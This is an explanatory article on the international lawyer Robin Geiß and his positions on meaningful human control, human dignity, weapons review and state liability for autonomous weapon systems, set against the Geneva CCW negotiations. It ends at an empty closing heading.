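# Robin Geiß on human control, accountability and the law of autonomous weapons

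## Who is Robin Geiß, and what is the dispute over autonomous weapons about?

Robin Geiß (also spelled Geiss) is a German international lawyer who works on the law of armed conflict and new military technology. Since April 2021 he has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Before that he was a professor at the University of Glasgow, where he wrote on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. His work on them deals mainly with which decisions humans must keep and who should be held accountable when such a weapon does unlawful harm. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a binding rule specific to them.

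Geiß earned a doctorate in law at Kiel and a master's degree at New York University. According to the United Nations, he was a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2004–05 and again from 2007 to 2010, and then a professor at Potsdam until 2013. The ICRC is the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Geiß joined Glasgow in 2013. His publication list on the University of Glasgow's *Professor Robin Geiss* page includes work on piracy, cyber warfare, drug treaties and Crimea, and a fairly small part of it concerns autonomous weapons. In January 2020 he also took a chair in IHL at the Geneva Academy, where he planned to concentrate on cyberwarfare and military uses of artificial intelligence, according to the Academy's *Robin Geiß is the New Swiss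 IHL Chair* (2020).

UNIDIR does research and gives advice but does not negotiate treaties. Germany is one of its larger backers. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Heiko Maas on the announcement of the appointment* (2021) welcomed Geiß's appointment and put the ministry's 2020 funding for the institute at more than one million euros.

### What an autonomous weapon is

One example is the loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives and explodes. For many of these weapons, a person watches a video feed and picks the target, but some use their own sensors and software to pick it.

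Suppose an army unit launches one of the second kind. Before launch, the crew sets an area, a flight time of one hour and a "target profile", in this case the outline and heat signature of a tank. The munition circles while its sensors scan the ground and its software compares what they detect with the profile. When the two match closely enough, the munition attacks without anyone confirming the match. The crew knows that it has launched an attack on tanks, but not which tank the munition will hit, or exactly where or when. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, says in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

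Selecting a target and attacking it are the "critical functions", and only autonomy in these counts. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a munition that flies itself to the area but waits for a person to choose the target is not an AWS, and neither is software that only recommends targets to an officer. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so even a landmine qualifies, since it goes off in response to whatever steps on it. Most armed drones in the news do not qualify, because a remote operator picks the target.

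Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a working description close to the ICRC's, covering any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters a human set beforehand, so the weapon in the example would be covered even though its crew had chosen "tanks". It also includes weapons that only destroy objects, despite the word "lethal".

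Armies already use such weapons, mostly in narrow settings. The ICRC describes systems that shoot down incoming missiles or strike radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and with an operator who can step in. It is concerned that the limits on where armies use these weapons and what they attack with them are loosening.

### Three rules and a review

Most of the legal argument is based on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), each of which requires a judgement that is hard to delegate to a weapon.

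*Distinction* requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The shape that matches the target profile may be a tank, but it may also be a large excavator or a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender. Tanks are the easy case because they are military by nature. A farm truck has the same outline whatever it carries, but it becomes a lawful target while it carries shells to the front and stops being one when it goes back to carrying hay.

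*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the munition has found a real tank parked beside a full bus, whether the attack is lawful depends on how many people are likely to die and on what the tank is worth at that moment. A tank holding the only bridge is worth more than one with a broken engine. A sensor can measure the tank's heat and shape but not its military value, which depends on the state of the battle.

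*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a column of refugees walks into the area twenty minutes after launch, somebody has to notice, decide that the attack must stop, and have a way to stop it.

The ICRC concludes from these rules that a commander who cannot know which vehicle the munition will strike must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. That may be possible for one hour over an empty stretch of desert, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a day over a town. Arguments about human control therefore often focus on how large an area the weapon covers, how long it is active and what types of target it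 can strike.

Long before any battle, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For the loitering munition, the reviewers would want to know how often the software mistakes an excavator for a tank, and whether fog or camouflage affects how often this happens. They might approve the weapon for use in open desert but not in towns.

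Each state reviews its own weapons. In its draft, the expert group encourages states to share their review practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The group also calls for a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Software that keeps learning in the field makes this difficult, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did when lawyers examined it.

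### What "human control" means

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that a human keep real, not just nominal, control over the critical functions. A person who presses a button whenever a screen lights up has nominal control. People disagree about how much more is necessary. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told the Geneva talks in May 2025 that control need not be absolute but that a human should exercise it at the time of the attack, "not long before". On that view, a kill switch is less useful the less time the operator has to use it, and limits set before launch become less useful as time passes.

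Negotiators now commonly use the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*, which means that the control required depends on the weapon and the circumstances of its use. To achieve this control, states "should", under the GGE on LAWS draft, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters. They should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself.

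Suppose the munition has no radio link after launch, but flies for only an hour over empty desert and destroys itself if it finds no target. A state could argue that this control is appropriate to the context, a standard that varies with the setting. The same weapon looks doubtful under the stricter reading of meaningful human control, which sets a minimum for every weapon, because nobody exercises any control when it dives. Human Rights Watch objected to the context-dependent standard, arguing that the level of control should determine whether a context is suitable, and not the reverse.

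In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), however, Human Rights Watch accepts either phrase and says that how a text characterises control matters more than the term. It objects that the draft calls for human control but does not prohibit weapons that inherently lack it.

That complaint concerns the *two-tier approach*, the most widely discussed plan for new rules. States would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an ICRC paper of June 2026, sets out a version that would prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people directly. All others would face limits on targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use. The tank-hunting munition would be regulated under this version, but it would be prohibited if its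 target profile were that of a walking person.

Supporters of the two-tier approach disagree considerably about what belongs in the first tier. The December 2025 draft would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It would also prohibit uses whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Existing law already forbids most of this. The draft does not ban weapons that target people, but the measures it recommends include restricting use to military objects.

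### The talks in Geneva and the main dispute

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the convention to cover particular weapons. The fourth protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and supporters of a new treaty often cite it as a precedent. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled autonomous weapons, and its running draft is called the rolling text. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group's mandate is to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The result could therefore be a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

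Consensus here means that any state can block a decision, so the final wording tends to be what the most reluctant state will accept. This happened most recently in November 2026, when a conference of the parties extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, by majority, as others did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. But it would bind only the states that joined, and those most advanced in these weapons could stay out.

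Nearly all participants in the debate accept that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument and argue that existing law suffices, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026). Many more states want new law. During the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

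The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any technology. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, holds that they already severely restrict autonomous weapons and prohibit some altogether. A state that follows these rules faithfully and reviews its weapons honestly will not send the munition over a crowded town.

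That case has two weaknesses. Under general rules, each state must decide how long a munition may loiter and over what area, and states acting in good faith can reach different answers. Some of what treaty supporters want also goes beyond the present rules. IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law, based at least partly on ethics.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the expert group, told Le Poidevin that some states see accountability gaps because IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. ABC News also describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing the technology.

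### Geiß as an adviser

Geiß has taken part in this dispute as an adviser as well as a scholar. The fullest account of his advisory work is *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study that his own university, Glasgow, submitted to the Research Excellence Framework. British funding bodies use the framework to grade universities, partly on their influence outside academia. Glasgow wrote the case study to demonstrate Geiß's influence, so it may overstate his role.

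According to the university, the German Foreign Office invited him to address a CCW experts' meeting in April 2016 and then commissioned him to edit a volume of the statements made there, which went to all 124 states then party to the convention. He also joined the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of scientists that a Berlin research institute set up with the ministry, and helped the panel work out what human control would require in practice. According to Glasgow, Germany took a step-by-step approach in those years, arguing that an effective ban on fully autonomous weapons needed the support of the countries developing them.

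The university also reports that Geiß spoke repeatedly with senior ICRC officials from 2013 to 2020. The ICRC's chief legal officer credited his research with "a distinct and material contribution" to its mapping of humanitarian needs. In 2019 he briefed a committee reviewing the ethical guidelines of Norway's state pension fund, which manages about one trillion dollars. Glasgow says the fund then barred investment in certain autonomous weapons. A member of the fund's Council on Ethics wrote that his research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition of the prohibited systems.

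The evidence for these claims is mostly letters from people who had invited him or worked with him. The letters are good evidence that officials sought his advice, but much weaker evidence that his advice changed policy. The Norwegian claim is the most specific, since it links one briefing to one rule change. The broadest claim is that his work was "instrumental" in shaping German policy by making human dignity and meaningful human control central to it. The university mainly supports this claim with a policy study he wrote in 2015 for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation.

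## Which decisions does he say must stay with a human, and is existing law enough?

In the summary of that study, *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), Geiß wrote that no completely autonomous weapons existed yet but that militaries were clearly moving towards them. He wanted regulation to start from the assumption that "critical decisions" may not be left to completely autonomous systems, for reasons of international law and ethics. He defined a decision as critical if it concerns important legal interests, in particular the rights to life and physical integrity. He held that a human must have the final decision and control where life and death are at stake.

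He asked the German government to pursue two goals: that states require the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions, and that they ban completely autonomous lethal weapons in a binding instrument. Germany was to pursue both mainly in the CCW talks "but also beyond them, if necessary", which left room for a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

"Highest possible" is a demanding standard. Read literally, it means that a loitering munition falls short if it selects a tank on its own when a radio link would have let a person confirm the target. The phrase ties control to what is technically feasible, whereas the later Geneva wording ties it to the context.

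Six months later Geiß narrowed the definition slightly. In a talk at NATO headquarters, which he quotes in the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), he defined critical decisions as those that "relate to the actual targeting process" and also concern life or physical integrity. This excludes software that schedules aircraft maintenance, for example, even though bad maintenance can also kill people. He also asked only for human "control" over life and death, where the study had asked for a "final decision and control". A final decision suggests that a person approves each strike, while control might only require limits set before launch. However, the quotation is only one paragraph long, so it is weak evidence that he meant to relax the standard.

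The scope of the proposed ban depends heavily on what "completely autonomous" means. Rauch (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und Völkerrecht*, a survey of the legal debate that draws closely on the German edition of the study, reports that Geiß distinguished autonomous systems from remote-controlled and automated ones. An automated system follows programmed commands predictably in a limited setting, but Geiß accepted that the boundary is not always exact, and states can exploit that. The physicist Jürgen Altmann spoke alongside Geiß at a Berlin internet research institute in July 2019, and his abstract in HIIG's *ReferentInnen* (2019) mentions definitions under which a weapon is autonomous only if it learns and has experience of itself. Anything simpler would count as "automatic", so a ban with such a definition would cover no weapon that anyone could build for decades.

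### Missiles and people

Some guns that defend ships can detect an incoming missile by radar, calculate its path and fire within seconds without anyone's approval. Such a gun performs both critical functions, which are defined by what the machine does, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. But the missile has nobody inside, and destroying it is not a critical decision under the 2015 definition, which depends on who could get hurt.

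At the other end is a machine that seeks out and attacks people. Something close to it already exists in the Korean border area. According to Rauch, fixed armed SGR-A1 robots there detect people with sensors and can shoot once a soldier approves. They also have a mode that doesn't require approval, though its users have allegedly never activated it. In that mode the software, rather than a human, would make the critical decision, and the robot would become the kind of weapon Geiß wanted states to ban. His distinction therefore applies more readily to uses than to hardware, which may be why the University of Glasgow describes his advice as separating "critical and uncritical uses" of artificial intelligence.

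Some cases in between are harder. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches an area for enemy radar and can attack it unaided if the crew enabled that mode before take-off. Its target is an object, but radar stations have operators. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) says that an autonomous weapon may never be able to target individual fighters in a crowded city lawfully, but that it is much easier to imagine one lawfully protecting a ship against incoming strike aircraft. Few civilians are likely to be near a strike aircraft on its attack run, but the aircraft usually has a pilot, and a decision to shoot it down concerns the pilot's right to life. So a use that raises few problems under the targeting rules can still be critical in Geiß's sense.

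Even the interceptor's decisions are critical to human life if its software could mistake an airliner for a missile, or if it fires over a city where debris will land on people. The definition does not specify how likely or how direct the harm must be. Geiß partly addressed this in his 2016 statement to the CCW, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, where he described the duty to reduce risk as light in an area without people and very heavy in a city.

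### Could a machine follow the rules?

Some of his reasons for keeping humans in charge concern the targeting rules. By Rauch's account, Geiß pointed out that many fighters wear no uniform, so distinguishing them from civilians often means interpreting behaviour, and that it is hard to program rules of conduct for ambiguous and unforeseen situations. He described proportionality as a complex, value-based judgement about all the circumstances of a single case, and Rauch lists him among those who doubt that a machine will ever be able to make it. An attacker must also take precautions from planning until the attack is over, and Geiß raised the possibility that any use of these weapons in areas with civilians breaks this rule from the start.

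The best-known opponents of this view are the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the military lawyer Michael Schmitt. They argue that a machine feels no fear, stress or anger, which are common causes of war crimes. It also has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it is surer whether a target is a soldier. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned strike against IHL before the weapon fires. Neither would rule out that a suitably programmed machine could apply proportionality at least as reliably as a human commander.

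IHL requires an attacker to spare civilians and refrain from excessive attacks, but it does not require the attacker to have intuitions. Rauch's objection that a governor has no human intuition or doubt is therefore true but does not settle much. If a machine met these requirements more reliably than soldiers do, its lack of intuition would be a poor reason to forbid it.

A stronger objection is that the governor would have to weigh things that have no common unit, such as a bus full of passengers and the loss of a tank. Commanders disagree about such cases. An engineer who writes a formula has to decide how much each counts, and the weapon would then apply that decision in thousands of situations the engineer never saw. This is a serious problem for proportionality in towns, but much less of one at sea or in an empty desert. Rauch is not persuaded by confining the weapons to areas that hold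 only lawful targets, because such areas are rare and a soldier there may surrender at any moment.

Doubts about what software can do also become outdated. Geiß expressed his in 2015, and by 2020 Rauch considered it impossible to foresee whether autonomous weapons would comply with the basic rules. If the case for human control rested only on these doubts, it would weaken as the software improved.

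### What dignity adds

If Arkin is right and a machine follows the targeting rules as well as a soldier, using it would not obviously violate the right to life. Rauch explains that a killing in an armed conflict violates that right if it is arbitrary, which depends on whether it breaks IHL and whether someone can be held to account for it. A killing by a machine that obeys IHL, with a state or a person answerable for it, would not be arbitrary, so Geiß's remaining argument is human dignity.

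Rauch, drawing on Geiß, describes the core of dignity as being perceived by others as an individual and treated as unique and valuable. A weapon that runs on algorithms lacks judgement, compassion and mercy, which Geiß regards as genuinely human qualities, so it cannot perceive its target as another person would. The target becomes a "mere object of a mathematically calculated decision to kill". Geiß concludes that a machine's decision over life and death violates human dignity. The argument holds however accurate the machine is, and it protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

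Geiß's argument is legal as well as ethical. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both refer to dignity, and Rauch cites him for the view that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, recognises it too. He also took up the theme in the German press. The University of Glasgow lists a guest column in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* about machines killing people, and a contribution to the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur in August 2015 about robots' lack of empathy. It dates the column to 7 June 2014 but says his influence on the debate began in 2015, so the column's year may be wrong.

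An obvious difficulty is that if dignity requires an attacker to perceive each victim as an individual, much lawful warfare violates it. Soldiers have killed strangers at long range for more than a century. An artillery crew that fires at a grid reference does not perceive anyone as unique and valuable, and neither does a submarine crew that launches a cruise missile.

Geiß's 2015 wording suggests an answer, because he insisted on a human's *final decision* as well as human perception. Someone in the artillery crew decided to attack this place at this time, and could have refused. The crew using the munition in the earlier example decided to attack any tank inside a certain area for an hour, though nobody decided to strike a particular tank. The gunner, similarly, decided to hit whoever was at the grid reference. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it shrinks as the area and time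 get smaller. On this reading, the dignity argument is strong against a weapon that roams for days looking for people, and fairly weak against one limited to ten minutes and a single field.

Mercy may be a better basis for the argument from dignity. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep or bathing in a river, and sometimes chooses not to. A machine that follows the rules perfectly, and has no further instructions, will shoot every time. Some people whom human soldiers would have spared would then die, without anyone having broken a rule. But soldiers who are capable of mercy are also capable of rage, and Arkin counts the absence of rage in the machine's favour. Whether soldiers spare more people out of mercy than they kill out of rage is an empirical question, and an argument from dignity was supposed to avoid depending on empirical questions.

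The 2016 volume that Geiß co-edited has a part on dignity and includes a chapter by the Düsseldorf philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher among the critics of relying on dignity in the case against these weapons. The editors therefore included a contributor who did not share Geiß's conclusion.

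Later critics have challenged the argument. Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* notes that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and without medical care. If autonomous weapons killed instantly, the article suggests, they might even be preferable on grounds of dignity. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the main threat to dignity lies in the relationship between weapons and their operators, because soldiers who feel further removed from the killing may kill more. That worry is reasonable, but it would support a ban only if operators did feel less responsible, which training or weapon design might prevent.

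Most replies to these critics come from others who share Geiß's view. Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that greater precision cannot make up for violating an individual's dignity, because human rights are not a numbers game. Researchers at SWP, the Berlin institute that set up the iPRAW panel, wrote that a person whom such a weapon selects becomes a data point, and that no technical improvement can change this. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer added the tactical argument that campaigners who rely on the rule of distinction imply that autonomous attacks on soldiers are acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed, and risk losing the argument once the sensors improve. The two German texts come close to Geiß's phrase about a mere object of calculation. None of these writers explains why the artillery shell is different.

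The legal argument also has a gap. Human rights treaties generally protect people over whom a state exercises jurisdiction, and in the Banković case of 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that bombing a place from the air, without troops on the ground, did not amount to exercising jurisdiction. Rauch reports that some lawyers would treat a drone that follows a person for hours differently, because they see the fear of death it causes as an extreme form of public power. Others consider the length of time irrelevant. Until courts settle the point, a state could argue that the treaties do not protect the people its weapons are most likely to kill. Geiß could rely instead on customary law, or on the binding ban he asked for, which would apply regardless of who had jurisdiction.

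### Is existing law enough?

The University of Glasgow's publication list includes a 2014 essay by Geiß on whether the law of weaponry was "keeping pace" with military technology. He and his co-editors, Nehal Bhuta and Susanne Beck, closed their 2016 volume with *Present futures*, a chapter of reflections and open questions. Geiß and the lawyer Henning Lahmann went further in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a chapter they wrote in 2017, asking whether IHL, a body of rules "conceived with human addressees in mind", is suitable for autonomous weapons at all.

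Whether the rules address people or machines matters, because IHL makes allowances for people. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged whether an attack was disproportionate by what a reasonably informed person in the circumstances could have expected. A sentry who fires at a car speeding towards a checkpoint may have made a reasonable mistake, since waiting another five seconds could have been fatal. If a robot stood there instead, only hardware would be at risk. According to Rauch, the 2015 study already raised the question of whether machines should meet stricter rules than soldiers because of their technical abilities and lack of emotion. Arkin's point then becomes a reason to demand more of the machine's owner, because if a robot can safely wait, perhaps the law should require it to. In his 2016 statement, Geiß mentioned programming a weapon to "shoot second" as one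 possible safeguard.

Rauch thinks that IHL can accommodate a stricter standard and should continue to cover every weapon. That seems right. The duty to take feasible precautions already requires more of an attacker who can do more, and holding fire is more feasible for a machine because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. But each state would have to adopt this reading, and a state that wants its robots to shoot first has little reason to adopt it.

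The University of Glasgow identifies three areas in which Geiß and Lahmann found the law unclear. One is testing under Article 36. Rauch notes that the article sets no procedure for the review, so it does not specify how many simulated battles are enough or what rate of wrong identifications is too high. Lawyers also disagree about whether states outside the protocol have the same duty. The *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, which Geiß helped write as a member of its expert group, concludes that they do, at least for means of warfare.

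They also found the rules on human-machine interaction unclear in light of human dignity and ethics. Lawyers often call a supervisor who can stop a weapon "on the loop", and one whose decision is required before it acts "in the loop". Rauch points out that a system may give the supervisor so much information, so quickly, that the supervisor cannot stop the weapon in practice. The targeting rules do not specify how much time or information a supervisor needs. This gap is awkward for Geiß's dignity argument, because a person who approves forty targets a minute has technically made forty final decisions but may not have perceived anyone as an individual.

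The remaining area is meaningful human control. Some requirement for control can be derived from existing rules, since an attacker must be able to call off an unlawful strike. But if a machine could apply distinction, proportionality and precautions as well as a person, those rules alone would give no reason to keep a person involved. A requirement for human control would then have to come from dignity or a new rule.

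Geiß returned to these issues in his July 2019 talk. In the abstract, which HIIG published, he asked whether current law can contain military uses of artificial intelligence, whether autonomous weapons will be able to comply with IHL, and whether its rules are still the right ones once machines take part in combat. He doubted that twentieth-century treaties still accurately reflect people's ethical concerns about such weapons. He also asked whether states need new rules to ban the weapons "or at any rate" to contain them. This is looser than the ban he had recommended in 2015, but the abstract is mostly questions, so it commits him to little.

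His early answer on whether existing law is enough therefore depends on the problem. If a weapon cannot comply with IHL, existing law already forbids its use, and states need a clearer idea of how to test the weapon and reduce the risk. If it can comply, IHL allows it to kill enemy soldiers, and anyone who objects on grounds of dignity needs either a contested reading of human rights law or a new treaty. This may explain two remarks Geiß made within about a week in April 2016. He told the CCW meeting that deploying autonomous weapons is not unlawful in itself and that a ban based on their unpredictability would go too far. At NATO on 18 April, he said that fully autonomous systems should not take critical decisions at all.

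## Who does he say should answer when an autonomous weapon does unlawful harm?

Geiß says the state that sends an autonomous weapon into battle should answer for any unlawful harm the weapon does. He took this position in his 2016 statement to the CCW experts, which the German Foreign Office reprinted in the volume he edited, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). According to the University of Glasgow, the meeting's chair, Ambassador Biontino, had asked him to analyse risk management and accountability.

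The hardest case he discussed is a weapon that passes every test and still goes wrong. Suppose an army properly reviews a loitering munition under Article 36 and approves it for attacks on military lorries. A commander launches it over an enemy supply road, where a dozen lorries are carrying families out of a threatened village. The software matches the lorries to its target profile because of a combination of low sun, dust and tarpaulins that never occurred in testing, and thirty people die. Nobody intended this or had any particular reason to expect it.

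### Why there may be nobody to convict

Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that a war crime requires the accused to have acted "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person accepts the possibility of harm without being certain that it will follow. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Unless another rule provides otherwise, the statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar by requiring intent and knowledge.

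The commander who launched the munition and the programmers helped to cause the thirty deaths, but that is not sufficient to make them guilty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) also distinguishes causing harm from being guilty of it. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Crootof reports a practical worry from Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) that operators, programmers and manufacturers would all blame one another. She replies that courts regularly sort out such disputes.

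This gap exists but is narrower than it sounds. If the test records had shown that the software confused covered lorries with military ones at dusk, and the commander had read them and launched at dusk anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the commander was reckless. The error would also no longer be unforeseen after the first convoy, because a commander who sent the same munition over a busy road again would know what it might do. But that depends on investigators finding the cause, which may be difficult in a program with millions of lines of code that no single engineer fully understands.

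Lowering the standard to negligence would close more of the gap. Crootof opposes this because she thinks it is unjust to convict people for unpredictable events they did not intend, and she fears that such convictions would discredit international criminal law as a whole.

### When the state is responsible

Geiß accepted much of this diagnosis. He told the meeting that traditional ways of holding someone accountable depend on control or foreseeability, and that more autonomy means less of both. But he denied that an accountability gap is "inevitable or insurmountable". He saw no conceptual barrier to holding a state or an individual accountable, though he conceded that the difficulties are greater in criminal law. He did not explain whom a court could convict in a case like the convoy, but he rejected making the robot itself answerable. The CCW states later took a similar position in guiding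 principles that, according to the German Federal Foreign Office, include human responsibility.

He argued that the state should be responsible when an autonomous weapon's risks materialise because it takes the strategic benefits. Even after thorough testing, an army knows that the weapon may do something unexpected but not what, which he called "predictable unpredictability". He rejected the view that whatever risk remains after an Article 36 review is generally acceptable.

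Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, a state answers for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Geiß thought attribution was easy to establish. Soldiers are organs of the state, so if a soldier decides to deploy a robot, everything the robot does on that mission counts as the state's conduct. Crootof reaches the same result whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or to a soldier. The convoy strike is therefore an act of the army and so of the state.

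Showing a breach is harder. Geiß pointed out that some rules of IHL are broken as soon as certain facts exist, while others are broken only if someone was at fault, through intent, recklessness or negligence, and that lawyers have not fully settled which rules belong in which group. If the rule against attacking civilians is of the first kind, the state broke it when the munition hit the lorries and owes full reparation. If the rule requires fault, there may be no breach, because the commander was not at fault and a machine has no mental states. Even if the law were on their side, the families could lose because, as Geiß also warned, it may be difficult to prove what went wrong inside such a complex system.

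So ordinary state responsibility gives no certain answer in the convoy case. Geiß proposed two ways around the problem and wanted states to use both.

### Due diligence before and during use

One of Geiß's proposals was to look beyond the strike to what the state had done to prevent unlawful harm. This is a test of due diligence, the duty to do what a reasonable actor would do in the circumstances. Geiß found a basis for it in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for the neglect, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

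He said the duty might involve, for example, real-time monitoring, devices that deactivate the weapon automatically, and cautious programming that makes it double-check a target. He placed these duties mainly before deployment, though monitoring and deactivation matter most once the weapon is in the air. Since the duties grow with the risk, they would be heavy on a road where civilians travel. They would also depend on how many tasks the army assigns to the weapon and how it works.

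In the convoy case, investigators would ask whether a reasonable army would have kept a video link to the munition, or banned launches at hours when villagers use the road. If so, and this army did neither, it breached its duty. An operator watching the video might have seen children on the lorries and aborted the attack.

Geiß acknowledged the weakness of this approach, which is that nobody yet knows what is reasonable for a technology without established standards or much practical experience. He said the duties "remain empty shells" until states specify what they require, so his main recommendation was that states do this. The request is fairly modest, since in his view the legal basis already exists.

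This may also have been his most influential point. In a letter quoted by the University of Glasgow, the ICRC's chief legal officer wrote that his interventions had "helped to shift debates about accountability and risk management", especially towards due diligence. An ICRC lawyer is well placed to notice such a shift, but the letter does not name any state that changed its position. The experts' current draft includes measures like those he listed, such as a means of deactivating the weapon in time, but others were also asking for these. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin has described state responsibility for military AI as still relatively underexplored, so any shift in the debate was probably limited.

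Due diligence also has a gap. If the army kept the video link, restricted the hours and did everything else a reasonable army would do, and the munition still struck in the two seconds before the operator could react, there was no breach and the families receive nothing. Crootof doubts that victims would do much better against a careless army, because it would be nearly impossible to prove a lack of care or to connect it to the deaths. That seems too pessimistic if states write specific duties, because a missing video link is easy to prove, unlike a vague failure to be careful.

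### Strict liability and the comparison with satellites

Geiß's other proposal was a future liability regime that would not require proof of fault, and he mentioned two versions. Under strict liability, the state pays for the convoy however careful the state was. Under presumed liability, the state pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. Presumed liability would help the families, since the army holds the test records and flight logs. But in the case that worried Geiß, an army with good records could still avoid paying, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay.

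He pointed to space law as a precedent. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight. But if the object hits another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. It claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million without admitting liability.

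The comparison holds in some respects. People on the ground gain nothing from a foreign satellite, cannot protect themselves from it and cannot investigate why it fell. The families on the lorries are in much the same position. The different rule for collisions in orbit also fits, because states that operate satellites have all accepted some risk, as soldiers have in war.

But any damage a satellite does on the ground is an accident, whereas munitions are meant to destroy things. Geiß acknowledged this and said that states would need to think further about how liability could work in armed conflict, with systems designed to cause damage. He also cited Volvo's promise to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology. That example is less helpful, because a carmaker has to worry about losing customers and being sued. The philosopher Peter Asaro drew this contrast with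 war when he told the Future of Life Institute, "You don't really have liability in war."

Crootof has developed the idea furthest. She proposes a category of "war torts", modelled on domestic tort law, which lets people claim compensation for injuries that are not crimes. A war tort would be a serious violation of IHL for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a war crime. She wants strict liability for autonomous weapons. The state's only defence would be to prove that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, so the families on the lorries would probably win.

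Geiß argues that strict liability also affects how often states use a weapon. If liability depends on carelessness, an army that follows the rules can launch a thousand munitions and pay nothing for the accidents. If it must pay for every accident, it has a reason to consider whether each launch is worth the risk.

Crootof's 2016 proposal would not cover a bystander who dies in a lawful attack on a real military lorry. In a later article, also called *War Torts*, she extended it to lawful harm to civilians, partly because the families of such bystanders have no remedy either (Crootof 2022). The extension would also simplify the convoy case, since nobody would need to decide whether the strike had broken a rule.

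### Can a state's money replace a person's punishment?

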